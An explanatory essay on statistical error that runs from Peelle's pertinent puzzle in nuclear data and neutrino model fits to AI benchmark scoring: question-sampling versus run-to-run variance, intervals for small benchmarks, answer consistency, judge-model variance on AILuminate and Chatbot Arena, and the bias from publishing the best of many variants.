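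The evaluator doesn't know μ, but can start with a guess and improve it. Chiba and Smith (1991), in *A Suggested Procedure for Resolving an Anomaly in Least-Squares Data Analysis*, proposed doing this by repeated calculation. Grosskopf, Vander Wiel and Neudecker (2024), in *Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle and D'Agostini Bias*, recommend a version that begins with the measured values. The first pass gives Peelle's 0.88. The second applies all the percentage errors to 0.88 instead of to the measured values, which makes the weights equal and gives 1.25. Further passes don't change the estimate. Lachaume (2021), in *Bias-free model fitting of correlated data in interferometry*, describes a similar remedy for astronomers who combine light from several telescopes, in which they fit the data without covariances and then use the fitted values to calculate the covariance matrix.

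The matrix should stay fixed during each pass. In maximum likelihood, which selects the value that makes the data most probable, the errors grow with each candidate value. A larger true value then makes the gap of 0.5 less improbable, and the estimate rises to 1.53, above both measurements. In simulations with 100 measurements each, Grosskopf and colleagues found that maximum likelihood did very well when the stated errors were correct, but much worse when the analyst assumed an independent error of 10% and the real one was 12%. The repeated calculation was unbiased in both cases.

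### More measurements make the bias worse

Dorigo (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Ordering*, gives a formula for the size of the mistake when the evaluator takes the shared error as a fraction of each measured value:

estimate = m / (1 + s²H)

Here m is the average weighted by the independent errors, s is the shared error as a fraction, and H is the chi-squared of the measurements around m, which measures how much they disagree. In Peelle's example m is 1.154, s is 0.2 and H is 7.69, so the estimate is 1.154/1.31 = 0.88. If the shared error is proportional to the true value, H contains no information about that value, but with the faulty matrix it still lowers the estimate.

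With N measurements, H is about N − 1 on average, so the bias grows with N. For 100 measurements with a shared error of 5%, the estimate would be about 20% too low. Grosskopf and colleagues show that the estimate approaches zero as more data are added, however small the shared error is.

A small bias is harder to notice. Grosskopf and colleagues fitted a curve to measurements of the average number of neutrons that plutonium-239 emits per fission. With a shared error of only 0.42%, the fit looked acceptable but lay 0.7% below the data on average. Multiplying the shared error by 4 and then by 16 made the bias obvious.

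Checking the coverage of the intervals may not reveal the mistake either. In one of Dorigo's examples, with three measurements, the faulty matrix changes the coverage by only about 0.002 percentage points. Even after both methods are adjusted to have identical coverage, in about 5% of repeated experiments only one of the two intervals contains the true value.

### The dispute over 0.88

Burr, Kawano and colleagues defend Peelle's answer in *Defense of the Least Squares Solution to Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle* (2011). They point out that if the covariance matrix is right, least squares gives the unbiased weighted average with the smallest variance. An estimate outside the range of the data can be reasonable, because two results with a large shared error will often both be too high or both too low. With Peelle's matrix and normally distributed errors, this happens about 80% of the time. The higher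 result has the larger variance, so it is more likely to be the one farther from the truth, which slightly favors a true value below both. In 10,000 simulations with a true value of 0.88, both results were too high in 57% of the cases where the first was larger than the second.

Hanson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 0.88 would be the correct estimate. A background signal grows steadily while the apparatus runs, and the physicists subtract an estimate of it from each measurement. The background is 1.5 times as large during one measurement as during the other. If their estimate of the growth rate is wrong, the errors in the two results will be in the ratio 1.5 to 1, as in Peelle's matrix. The error is additive, and its size depends on when each measurement took place. The measured values happen to have the same ratio.

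Peelle's wording doesn't specify whether the shared error adds to the results or multiplies them. An additive error can also be the same size in both results, for example if both laboratories subtracted the same background. That would give a third answer. The estimate depends on these details:

| Assumption about the errors | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Shared error is 20% of each measured value | 0.88 ± 0.22 |
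| Shared error is the same amount, 0.3, in both results | 1.15 ± 0.31 |
| Shared error is 20% of the true value, independent errors are 10% of each measured value | 1.15 ± 0.25 |
| All errors are fractions of the true value | 1.25 ± 0.27 |

Dorigo credits Neudecker, Frühwirth and Leeb with a particularly clear diagnosis of the case where the shared error multiplies the results. They attributed the bias to the covariance matrix, because evaluators had built it from measured values that each contain their own random error. Building the matrix from one common estimate of the true value instead removes the bias. Burr and colleagues largely agree, saying that for a multiplicative error the puzzle appears only because evaluators fill in the matrix with the measured values. They defend least squares when the matrix is known. Little about the mathematics is still in dispute, and the remaining question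 is how the laboratories made their measurements.

If nobody can answer that question, Hanson and colleagues suggest averaging the estimates from the plausible models. Giving equal weight to Peelle's matrix and to one version of the multiplicative model gives 1.04 ± 0.30. This result reflects the uncertainty, but averaging is a poor substitute for asking the laboratories, and they end the paper by urging experimenters to publish more details.

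None of the answers in the table explains why the results are so far apart. If all errors are fractions of a true value of 1.25, the gap of 0.5 is 2.8 times its expected size. An evaluator who fixed the covariance matrix would still have reason to suspect an unrecognized uncertainty.

### Neutrino experiments

Neutrino physicists have run into the same kind of problem with much larger datasets. Abe, Aliaga-Soplin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Neutrino-Nuclei Interaction Models*, use "Peelle's puzzle" to mean any fit made worse by improper treatment of the data, the model or the comparison between them. In such fits, the curve usually lies well below the data.

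In one case study, Abe and colleagues fitted a simulation program called GENIE to results from the MicroBooNE detector. MicroBooNE's physicists had corrected their data for the detector's blurring, a correction that also smooths the data in a known way. When Abe and colleagues smoothed the model's predictions in the same way, the fit to one dataset was good, with a chi-squared of 56 for 69 degrees of freedom (about 69 is expected). When they left out the smoothing, chi-squared rose to 247 and the fitted curve was clearly at the wrong height. For a simpler dataset with fewer points, the omission did little harm.

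Another case study used NEUT, a different simulation program, and data from the Japanese experiment T2K. The measured total cross section was 5.64 ± 0.72, in units of 10⁻³⁸ cm² per carbon atom. NEUT predicted 6.27 before the fit and 3.54 after it, although the fit had reduced chi-squared. Letting more of the model's parameters vary raised the fitted total only to 4.13. Abe and colleagues think the model was too inflexible to match the data. T2K's results also depend on the neutrino beam's actual energy spectrum, while the predictions assumed a nominal one, and a mismatch between the two can also make the fitted total too low. They consider this less likely, partly because fitting GENIE to the same data didn't lower its total. This is weak evidence, because GENIE's total before the fit was 3.00, already far below the measurement.

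The paper recommends that experimenters fit a model to their own data before publishing, since they are best placed to notice a mismatch. It also recommends that they publish the smoothing matrix, include the model's uncertainties in the comparison, and check the fit in each independent direction of the data, because an acceptable overall chi-squared can hide a serious disagreement in one direction.

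For older data that nobody can repair, Abe and colleagues propose quantile mapping, which enlarges the uncertainties where the data and model disagree most, until the disagreements have the spread expected from chance. They tested it on a fit without the smoothing, in which some parameters were up to six standard deviations from their values in the correct fit. Quantile mapping reduced this to two or less. Like the unrecognized uncertainties in nuclear data, it reduces the harm from a faulty comparison but does not correct the fault.

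### Fixed and proportional errors in a benchmark score

None of these papers discusses AI benchmarks, so applying them to graders is an inference. Suppose a grader rejects one correct answer in ten and never accepts a wrong one. A model with a true score of 90% loses 9 points and gets 81%, while one with a true score of 50% loses 5 points and gets 45%.

The error is 10% of the true score, so the evaluator has to divide the observed score by 0.9, which corrects 81% to 90%. Adding 10% of the observed score would give only 89.1%. An evaluator who has studied only the stronger model might treat the error as a fixed 9 points, and would then correct the weaker model's score to 54% instead of 50%.

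That correction requires knowing the grader's error rate. An evaluator who knows only that the grader could be wrong by about 10% of the true score in either direction can make Peelle's mistake. For example, the evaluator might split 1,000 questions at random into 20 batches of 50 and find an average score of 80%. If the evaluator set the shared error to 10% of each batch's observed score, combining the batches by least squares would typically give about 67%. If the evaluator instead set it to 10% of a single estimate of the true score for all batches, the result would be 80%, give or take 8 points for the grader's error.

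Other faults relate to the true score differently. A grader that accepts one wrong answer in ten adds 1 point at a true score of 90% and 5 points at 50%, because weaker models give more wrong answers. Errors in the answer key can shift every score by the same number of points. If the key is wrong for 15 of 500 questions, and every model answers those 15 correctly because they are easy, every model loses 3 points.

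The difference matters even when evaluators only want to compare models. A fixed error cancels when they subtract one score from another, but a proportional error doesn't. The grader that rejects one correct answer in ten turns true scores of 90% and 50% into 81% and 45%, which shrinks the gap from 40 points to 36. Checking the grader's marks for one model wouldn't show which kind of error it makes, so evaluators would need to check its marks for both strong and weak models.

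## Question choice and repeated runs: separating two kinds of statistical error

An evaluator can separate question-sampling error from run-to-run error by asking a model the same question many times. The model starts afresh each time, so any variation in its scores on one question is run-to-run variation. Differences in score between questions that remain after many runs come from the questions. Wang points out that experimenters who study people can rarely do this, because people remember their earlier answers. It is also easier than separating the errors of two laboratories that disagree, for which nuclear evaluators need an anchor or a prior.

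### The law of total variance

Let pᵢ be a model's chance of answering question i correctly, and p its average chance over all N questions in a benchmark. If someone picks a question at random and runs the model once, the mark is 1 or 0, and its variance is p(1 − p). The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

p(1 − p) = (1/N) Σ(pᵢ − p)² + (1/N) Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part, Q, measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. The second part, R, measures how unpredictable the model is on a single question, averaged over the questions.

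Two models can both score 50% on average but have different values of Q and R. One always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, so Q is 0.25 and R is zero. The other has a 50% chance of solving each question, so Q is zero and R is 0.25. With 100 questions and one run, both scores have a standard error of 5 points, and the scores alone can't distinguish the models.

Repeated runs have different effects on the two models. Averaging K runs divides R by K but leaves Q unchanged, so the standard error of the average is

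√((Q + R/K) / N)

After 100 runs, the second model's standard error falls from 5 points to 0.5. The first model's stays at 5, because it gives the same result every time and might have scored higher or lower on a different set of 100 questions.

### Estimating both parts from repeated answers

The chances pᵢ are unknown, so Wang estimates Q and R from K answers to each question. If a fraction m of the answers to a question are correct, the estimated run variance for that question is m(1 − m) × K/(K − 1). The estimate of R is the average of these variances over all questions. The estimate of Q is the variance of m across questions, minus the estimated R divided by K.

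The subtraction corrects for luck in the model's answers. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each question right and answers each one five times. It will get some questions right four or five times and others once or never, and the fractions will have a variance of about 0.05. Without the subtraction, an evaluator would mistake this variance for differences in difficulty between questions. Adding questions wouldn't remove the error, because the same excess arises on every question. Wang tested the subtraction on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, by comparing pairs of models with five answers per question. Without it, the estimates of question variance were typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

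Evaluators often estimate run-to-run error more simply, by running the whole benchmark a few times and calculating the spread of the final scores. This is correct on average but very imprecise. Wang simulated 100 questions with five runs each, where every answer had a 50% chance of being right, so the true run-to-run standard error was 5 points. Estimates from the five final scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates from Wang's method, which uses the individual answers. With the simple method, 95% of estimates would fall between about 1.7 and 8.3 points, compared with 4.8 to 5.2 points for Wang's.

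Wang's method is more precise because it uses all 500 answers and assumes that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next. This assumption is reasonable when runs differ only in the model's random choice of words. It fails if the evaluator retrains the model for each run, since a bad training run can lower the score on many questions at once. A server outage could have the same effect. If the final scores vary much more than expected from the variation in individual answers, the evaluator should look for something that affected whole runs, although five runs would reveal only a large effect.

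### Comparing two models

The same law applies to the difference between two models' scores on each question. A paired comparison cancels the question variance that both models share, but each model's score varies independently between runs, so the two run variances add.

Wang measured these errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. For most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two similar models was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the difference between two models scoring near 70% would have a standard error of about 2 points, so it would need to be about 4 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

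Wang explains this with a simple model of difficulty in which the chances pᵢ follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, with many values near 0 and 1 and fewer in between. Q and R are then each exactly half of p(1 − p). If two models have the same chance as each other on every question, the question variance of the difference is zero and the run variance is twice R, which is again p(1 − p). The distribution fits the results well, but on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, weak models that mostly guess have a larger error than the rule predicts. Two results on SWE-bench Verified also departed from the rule, because the coding system SWE-Fixer had used a fixed filter instead of a fresh answer from the model.

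In most of the paired comparisons, run-to-run error was larger than question-sampling error. On MATH500, the question-sampling standard error was typically less than half the run-to-run standard error. It was about a sixth of the run-to-run standard error for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified. Evaluators can therefore detect much smaller differences by asking each question several times.

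For example, Wang considers two models that score about 50% on HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming tasks. If evaluators compare two single-run scores and ignore which questions each model solved, the models must be 11 points apart for the difference to be significant. Averaging many runs or pairing the questions lowers this threshold only to 8 points, because averaging leaves the question-sampling error and pairing leaves the run-to-run error. Evaluators who do both can detect differences of 2 to 4 points without writing new questions.

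Which error is larger also depends on the settings. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models understand what short programs do, run-to-run error was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question-sampling error was larger at 0.2, but the total error hardly changed. At the lower temperature, a model gives the same answer more often, so it tends to get each question either always right or always wrong. Its scores are therefore steadier across repeated runs on the same questions, but a new set of questions would shift the result about as much as before.

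Averaging over enough runs can make a difference between models statistically significant even if few users would notice it. In one of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another has a 61% chance. Both would score 100% if they could take a majority vote over many answers to each question. Averaging makes an estimate of expected accuracy more precise, but evaluators still have to decide whether expected accuracy is what they care about.

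### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Only R contributes to the error in benchmark accuracy, so enough runs can make that error as small as the evaluator likes. Q also contributes to the error in generalized accuracy, and repeated runs can't remove it.

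Suppose a model scores 70% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, and Q and R are equal, as in Wang's simple model. The standard errors, in percentage points, would be:

| Runs of the benchmark | For benchmark accuracy | For generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

The usual formula gives 3.3 points for a single run. This is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, because it treats differences in difficulty as error even though the questions are fixed. NIST's researchers found the same pattern when they tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond. The usual intervals were valid for generalized accuracy, where several runs per question narrowed them somewhat, but much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. Two models could therefore differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population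 of questions.

Most people who read a benchmark score want to know how the model will do on other questions, so they need the wider interval. Benchmark accuracy is the right target when the questions matter in themselves. Wang's example is a list of important unsolved problems, where solving even one would be impressive however long the list is. Intervals that count only the variation between reruns describe benchmark accuracy, even if readers assume they also cover other questions.

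### A statistical model of question difficulty

NIST also estimated generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a standard tool in other fields that AI evaluators rarely use. The model works with the logit of a probability, which is ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, one of 80% has a logit of about 1.4, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, give the general form for right-or-wrong answers:

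logit(p) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ

Each X describes something about the test, such as which model is answering or which subject the question covers, and each β is the size of its effect. "Mixed" means that the statistician estimates some effects individually and treats others as random draws from a distribution. A simple version for several AI models answering the same questions is

logit(pᵢⱼ) = aⱼ + bᵢ, with bᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

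Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that model j answers question i correctly, aⱼ is the model's ability, and bᵢ is the question's easiness, which is negative for hard questions.

A model with ability 1.4 has an 80% chance of answering a typical question (b = 0) correctly. The chance falls to about 35% on a harder question with b = −2 and rises to about 92% on an easier one with b = 1. Generalized accuracy is the average of this chance over the whole distribution of b. If σ is 2, it is about 70%, lower than the 80% for a typical question, because hard questions lower the average more than easy ones raise it.

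The easiness values have the same role here as the laboratories' systematic errors in the uranium example. Each is an unknown with a prior, and many data points share it. The same ambiguity also arises, because every predicted chance would stay the same if all the questions became easier by 1 and all the models' abilities fell by 1. Fixing the average of b at zero resolves this, but only by assuming that the benchmark's questions are a fair draw from the population, an assumption that no number of models or runs can test.

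NIST applied its model to GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). The estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages, but in many cases the intervals were narrower than those from any other method. The extra precision depends on assumptions that, if correct, supply information that would otherwise require more data. The simple version above assumes that the easiness values follow a bell curve, that the questions are independent draws, and that a question that is hard for one AI model is equally hard for all the others on the logit scale. If these assumptions are wrong, the intervals may be too narrow.

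Evaluators can check some of these assumptions with the estimated easiness values. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions, so a single bell curve for all subjects may be too simple. The question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to the estimates. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people.

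The model also separates the two variances for each task. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin task, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the fallacy task, they more often gave different answers when asked the same question again. An evaluator who can run more tests should therefore favor new questions for the penguin task and extra runs for the fallacy task.

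### Benchmarks with few questions

All the intervals so far rely on the normal approximation, which assumes that a score's error follows a bell curve. The approximation fails on small benchmarks. If a model gets 18 of 20 questions right, the usual 95% interval runs from 77% to 103%, but a score can't exceed 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. One is a Bayesian interval based on the uniform prior described earlier. After S right answers to N questions, the posterior is a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. For 18 right answers out of 20, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from about 70% to 97%. The other is the Wilson interval, which contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising. In this example, it is almost the same as the Bayesian interval.

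The usual standard error formula fails for much the same reason as the least squares estimate in Peelle's puzzle, because both calculate the error from the measured value. A perfect score would have a standard error of zero, so it would outweigh all the other results in an average weighted by the inverse square of the error. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the error from each possible value of the true accuracy.

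In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, the Bayesian and Wilson intervals had close to the right coverage at every size from 3 to 100 questions. The usual intervals had too little coverage, as did bootstrap intervals, which evaluators compute by repeatedly resampling the questions. The main test favored the Bayesian method because the researchers drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones.

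When several questions share a passage or a topic, the usual remedy is a corrected standard error like the one Miller calculated for DROP. In the simulations, intervals with this correction were also too narrow on small benchmarks. Only a Bayesian model that included these groups of questions had the right coverage at every benchmark size.

Bayesian methods can fail on larger benchmarks for computational reasons. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports that a Bayesian method for paired comparisons on small benchmarks deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. Bowyer and colleagues' paired method draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weights each by how well it fits the data. With many questions, almost all the candidates fit poorly and a handful get nearly all the weight, which may cause the deterioration. Arawjo's software chooses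 a method according to the size and type of the data, and gives no statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, developed their HiBayES software for expensive tests with fewer than 20 data points each. It uses partial pooling, in which the estimate for each group of questions moves towards the average of all the groups. Groups with little data move furthest. On the logit scale, the weight on a group's own data is roughly

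(spread between groups)² / ((spread between groups)² + (group's standard error)²)

One example uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A plain average over all questions would be about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall accuracy was midway between the two fields, with an interval wide enough to include both.

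With little data, the prior on the spread between groups strongly affects the result. Luettgau and colleagues' prior puts most of the probability on spreads below 0.2, although coding and reasoning turned out to be about 1.8 apart on the logit scale. They had thousands of answers, which overrode the prior. If the model had instead answered ten questions in a field and got five right, a spread of 0.1 would give those answers only about 2% of the weight, while a spread of 1 would give them about 71%. Anyone who uses partial pooling on a very small test should show how the result changes with this prior.

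Their rule for comparing models is also risky with few data points. If one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, they conclude that the two perform equally well. But a model that gets 8 of 10 questions right has an interval from about 48% to 94%, which contains the narrow interval of a model that gets 4,000 of 5,000 right. With only ten questions, the first model could still be much better or much worse than the second.

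Better statistics can't make a small benchmark precise. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted the chances pᵢ with a single Beta curve, or with a mixture of up to four if that fitted the data better. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, they used five runs per problem. Their 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide because they included the uncertainty from having so few problems. For all 20 models tested, the intervals contained the result from 80 runs. This is a weak test because the 80 runs used the same 30 problems, so it couldn't show whether the intervals are wide enough to account for a different choice of problems.

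### Getting the same question right every time

The split between Q and R also affects what users experience. Suppose two models score 90%. One always solves 90% of the questions and never solves the rest, while the other has a 90% chance of solving each question. If each question is asked four times, the first model gets all four right on 90% of the questions, and the second does so on about 66%.

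In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to separate NIST guidance on running benchmarks, Princeton researchers argue that evaluators should report this difference. Developers can work on the tasks an AI agent fails, or keep the agent away from them, only if it fails the same tasks on every run. The researchers ran each task five times and recommend that evaluators treat repeated runs as a basic requirement.

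Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency on questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as counting objects in a picture. The benchmark has 136 groups of four closely related questions, and 18 models answered each question six times. The five most consistent models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four runs each, for 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

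Single-try accuracy alone isn't enough to predict that figure. The five models averaged about 97% on a single try. If their failures were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about 60% of the time. If each model either always or never solved a given question, with failures independent between questions, the figure would be about 88%. The best models are close to this second case, so most of their failures recur on the same questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

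Consistency can also improve a lot while single-try accuracy barely changes. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the single-try score rose from 96.8% to 97.8%, while the score on the 16-answer measure rose from 83.4% to 92.4%.

Among the 12 best models, failing one question in a group only weakly predicted failing a reworded version of it, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.20. At those correlations, the standard formula for grouped data makes the 544 questions equivalent to about 340 to 430 independent ones. If the reworded versions had added no new information, the 544 would have been equivalent to only 136. A model's failure on one version of a question is therefore limited evidence that it lacks the underlying skill.

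The 86% applies only to easy questions that tend to trip models up, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several existing models had failed it in four attempts. Of the 18 models tested, 16 were released after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the questions weren't selected against those models specifically. Those models may still share weaknesses with their predecessors, and their accuracy is probably higher on everyday questions than on these.

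### Where a grader's errors end up

Neither Wang nor NIST measures grader bias. Both take the marks as given, so any grading errors affect the score or one of the two variances.

Suppose a model answers all 500 questions correctly on every run, but the answer key is wrong for 25 of them. The model scores 95% each time. R is zero, and Q is 0.0475, as if the 25 questions were too hard for the model. The 95% interval for generalized accuracy runs from about 93% to 97%, which excludes the true value of 100%. If a language model graded the answers, its random errors would instead add to R and look like inconsistency in the model under test.

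Estimates of question difficulty can help find errors in the answer key, since a question that every strong model fails is worth checking. But such a question may still be sound. In one of Kelly and colleagues' groups, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, although human reviewers had confirmed that its answer was correct and unambiguous.

Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade every answer. They then had Claude Fable 5.2 review a sample of the answers marked wrong, and estimated that about 3% of all answers marked wrong might have been correct. They didn't review answers marked right, so they couldn't estimate how often the grader had accepted a wrong answer. The reviewer was also a language model, so it may make some of the same mistakes as the grader.

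## Choice of grader: safety ratings and Chatbot Arena under several judge models

A grader that marks too generously inflates a model's score no matter how many times the model is asked the same questions. An evaluator can learn something about grading errors by giving the same answers to several graders, much as nuclear data evaluators compare results from different laboratories. This is easiest when the graders are language models, usually called judges, which can mark thousands of answers repeatedly at little cost.

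In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing of New York University treats the choice of judge as one of several sources of error and estimates the size of each. The method adapts generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements of human behavior.

### One term for each source of error

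In simplified form, the model for a single mark is

mark = average + question + wording + judge + (question × wording) + (question × judge) + (wording × judge) + repeat

"Wording" is the phrasing of the judge's instructions, and "repeat" is the variation when the same judge marks the same answer again under the same instructions. The terms with a × are interactions, the effects of particular combinations. A judge that is lenient about everything has a positive judge effect. A judge that is lenient about medical advice but not about violence shows a question-by-judge interaction, and one that becomes strict only under instructions that mention "any possible harm" shows a wording-by-judge interaction. The full model also has terms for temperature and for more complicated combinations.

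To separate these effects, every judge marks every answer under every wording, several times. Statistical software then estimates a variance component for each term, and a formula predicts the variance of the average score for any design:

variance = Q/N + W/V + J/M + QW/(N·V) + QJ/(N·M) + WJ/(V·M) + R/(N·V·M·K)

Here N is the number of questions, V the number of wordings, M the number of judges and K the number of repeats. Q, W, J and R are the variance components for questions, wordings, judges and repeats. QW, QJ and WJ are the variance components for the interactions, not products.

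Adding questions reduces every term divided by N, but not J/M, which falls only when judges are added. Adding repeats reduces only the last term, which is usually small already because it is also divided by the other three numbers.

The formula applies when a score has to meet a fixed standard, such as a minimum safety rating. If the goal is only to rank two models, and the same judge scores both under the same wording, the judge's general leniency cancels and J/M drops out, but any preference for one model's style remains. Messing notes that the decomposition leaves out interactions between the judge and the model under test, so it is little help in estimating this kind of favoritism.

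### AILuminate: the judges matter more than the questions

AILuminate is a safety benchmark that tests whether models give unacceptable answers in 12 hazard categories, such as hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. MLCommons publishes the benchmark and funded Messing, who also lists MLCommons as an affiliation.

The experiment used 36 AILuminate questions, three from each category, with answers from four models: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. After Messing dropped three refusals, 141 answers remained, and the analysis treats each as a separate item. Three judges each classified every answer as safe or unsafe eight times under each combination of five wordings and three temperatures, for 50,760 calls in total. They rated about 94% of the answers safe, and most of the variance came from borderline answers where the judges disagreed about whether a refusal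 was adequate.

The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safe rate. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular items, 20.8% from differences between items in the same category, and 12.4% from the wording-by-judge interaction. Wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. Repeats varied a lot on individual items, but they also contributed less than 0.5% because the average covers many calls.

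The formula can scale these shares to a cheaper design. The table sets the total variance of the full experiment at 100:

| Source | 5 wordings, 3 judges | 1 wording, 1 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8 | 131 |
| Items within a category | 20.8 | 21 |
| Item × judge | 16.7 | 50 |
| Wording × judge | 12.4 | 186 |

With one judge and one wording, the interaction between them becomes the largest source of error, although wording on its own hardly matters. Each judge seems to react to the instructions in its own way, and these reactions largely cancel when an evaluation uses several judges and several wordings. One wording is therefore not enough with a single judge, despite the figure of 0.5%.

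Messing compared 360 possible designs. The cheapest common design gives 141 items to one judge under one wording. Marking fewer items with more judges would lower the standard error by 9% for the same money. Three judges and three wordings cost nine times as much and cut the standard error by 49%, which matches the prediction from the four rows of the table. Beyond roughly 1,000 calls, extra spending reduces the error very little. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the cheapest design but reduce the error by only about another 5%.

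Adding questions would help less, because the judge and wording-by-judge terms would remain even with unlimited questions. Those terms make up 56% of the variance in the full experiment, so the standard error would fall by at most a quarter. AILuminate's private test set has 12,000 prompts, so its question-sampling error should already be small compared with any error from its graders.

MLCommons uses a fixed ensemble of evaluator models for its official grades, rather than a single judge. It grades each model's violation rate relative to a reference model's, which may cancel some of the ensemble's leniency. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far off the official grades are. The experiment's main recommendation, to use several judges, also favors its funder's existing practice.

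### How much three judges can show

The 43.8% depends on what the three judges are taken to represent. If an evaluator only wants the average result from these three, the judge term is zero, because all three took part. If they stand for all the judges that someone might reasonably have picked, the judge term is a real error. This is the same choice as between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, applied to judges instead of questions.

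Messing takes a middle position, treating the judges as deliberately chosen rather than as a random sample, and computes their variance by dividing by three. If the judges were a sample from a wider population, the divisor would be two and the judge share would rise to about 54%. An earlier version of the paper used the same 141 items but recommended spending money on more items first, because its formula had no term for the judges' overall leniency.

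Three judges also give a very rough estimate of how much judges differ in general. If judges' leniency is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to about six times it. The nuclear evaluators had the same trouble estimating unrecognized uncertainty from a few laboratories.

Two other simplifications could change each source's estimated share. The four models' answers to the same question probably all depend partly on its difficulty, so treating them as separate items may understate question-sampling error. The statistical model is also linear, which the paper recommends for rates between 30% and 70%, but the safe rate here was 94%. Messing expects the ranking of the sources to be more reliable than the exact percentages. In simulations, the method picked the most useful design change 98% of the time when the statistical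 model's assumptions held, and its predictions were off by at most 9% when several assumptions failed.

### Chatbot Arena: more matches and less coverage

On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Collecting votes is slow, so developers increasingly ask judge models to choose instead. Messing took 4,676 Arena matches on creative writing, coding, factual questions and persuasion, and had three judge models score both answers in each match under each of five prompt wordings, giving fifteen combinations of judge and wording.

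To test coverage, Messing took the average over all the matches and all fifteen combinations of judge and wording as the true value. He then drew random samples of matches and computed the usual 95% interval from a single combination. With 100 matches, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. With 2,000, they contained it just under 80% of the time. Intervals that included the variation between judges and wordings kept at least 95% coverage at every sample size.

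Even small differences between the combinations could cause this. The proportion was about 39%, so the usual interval is plus or minus 9.6 percentage points with 100 matches and 2.1 with 2,000. If the fifteen combinations typically differ from their average by only 1.3 points, the difference barely affects how often the wide interval contains the true value, but the narrow one often misses it. With 20,000 matches, coverage would fall below 40%.

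These intervals cover the average judgment of three judge models, which may differ from what people think. The Arena votes provide a separate check. Leaving out ties, a single judge that rated each answer from 1 to 5 agreed with the human vote in 67.0% of matches. Averaging over judges and wordings raised this to 74.9%. When the judges picked a winner directly, averaging raised agreement from 68.3% to 71.9%. Even after averaging, the judges disagreed with about a quarter of the votes. Some of that disagreement must come from the voters, since two people shown the same pair of answers won't always choose the same one.

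### Publishing the best of 27 variants

Random error in a score becomes an upward bias when a developer tests many variants of a model and publishes only the best result. Messing recounts that other researchers found Meta had tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before the model's launch and published only the one that scored highest.

If the variants are equally good and their errors are independent, the expected advantage is

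advantage = (expected maximum of K standard normal draws) × (standard deviation of the error)

Here K is the number of variants. The expected maximum is zero for K = 1, about 1.5 for K = 10 and about 2.0 for K = 27. So a developer who tests 27 equally good variants and publishes the highest score can expect it to be about two standard deviations too high.

Messing estimated this advantage by resampling the Arena matches. Arena ratings use the Elo scale from chess, where a 56-point lead means winning about 58% of matches.

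| How the leaderboard scores matches | Expected advantage from the best of 27 |
|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 Elo |
| 1 judge, 1 wording | 56 Elo |
| 1 judge, 5 wordings | 46 Elo |
| 3 judges, 1 wording | 46 Elo |
| 3 judges, 5 wordings | 32 Elo |

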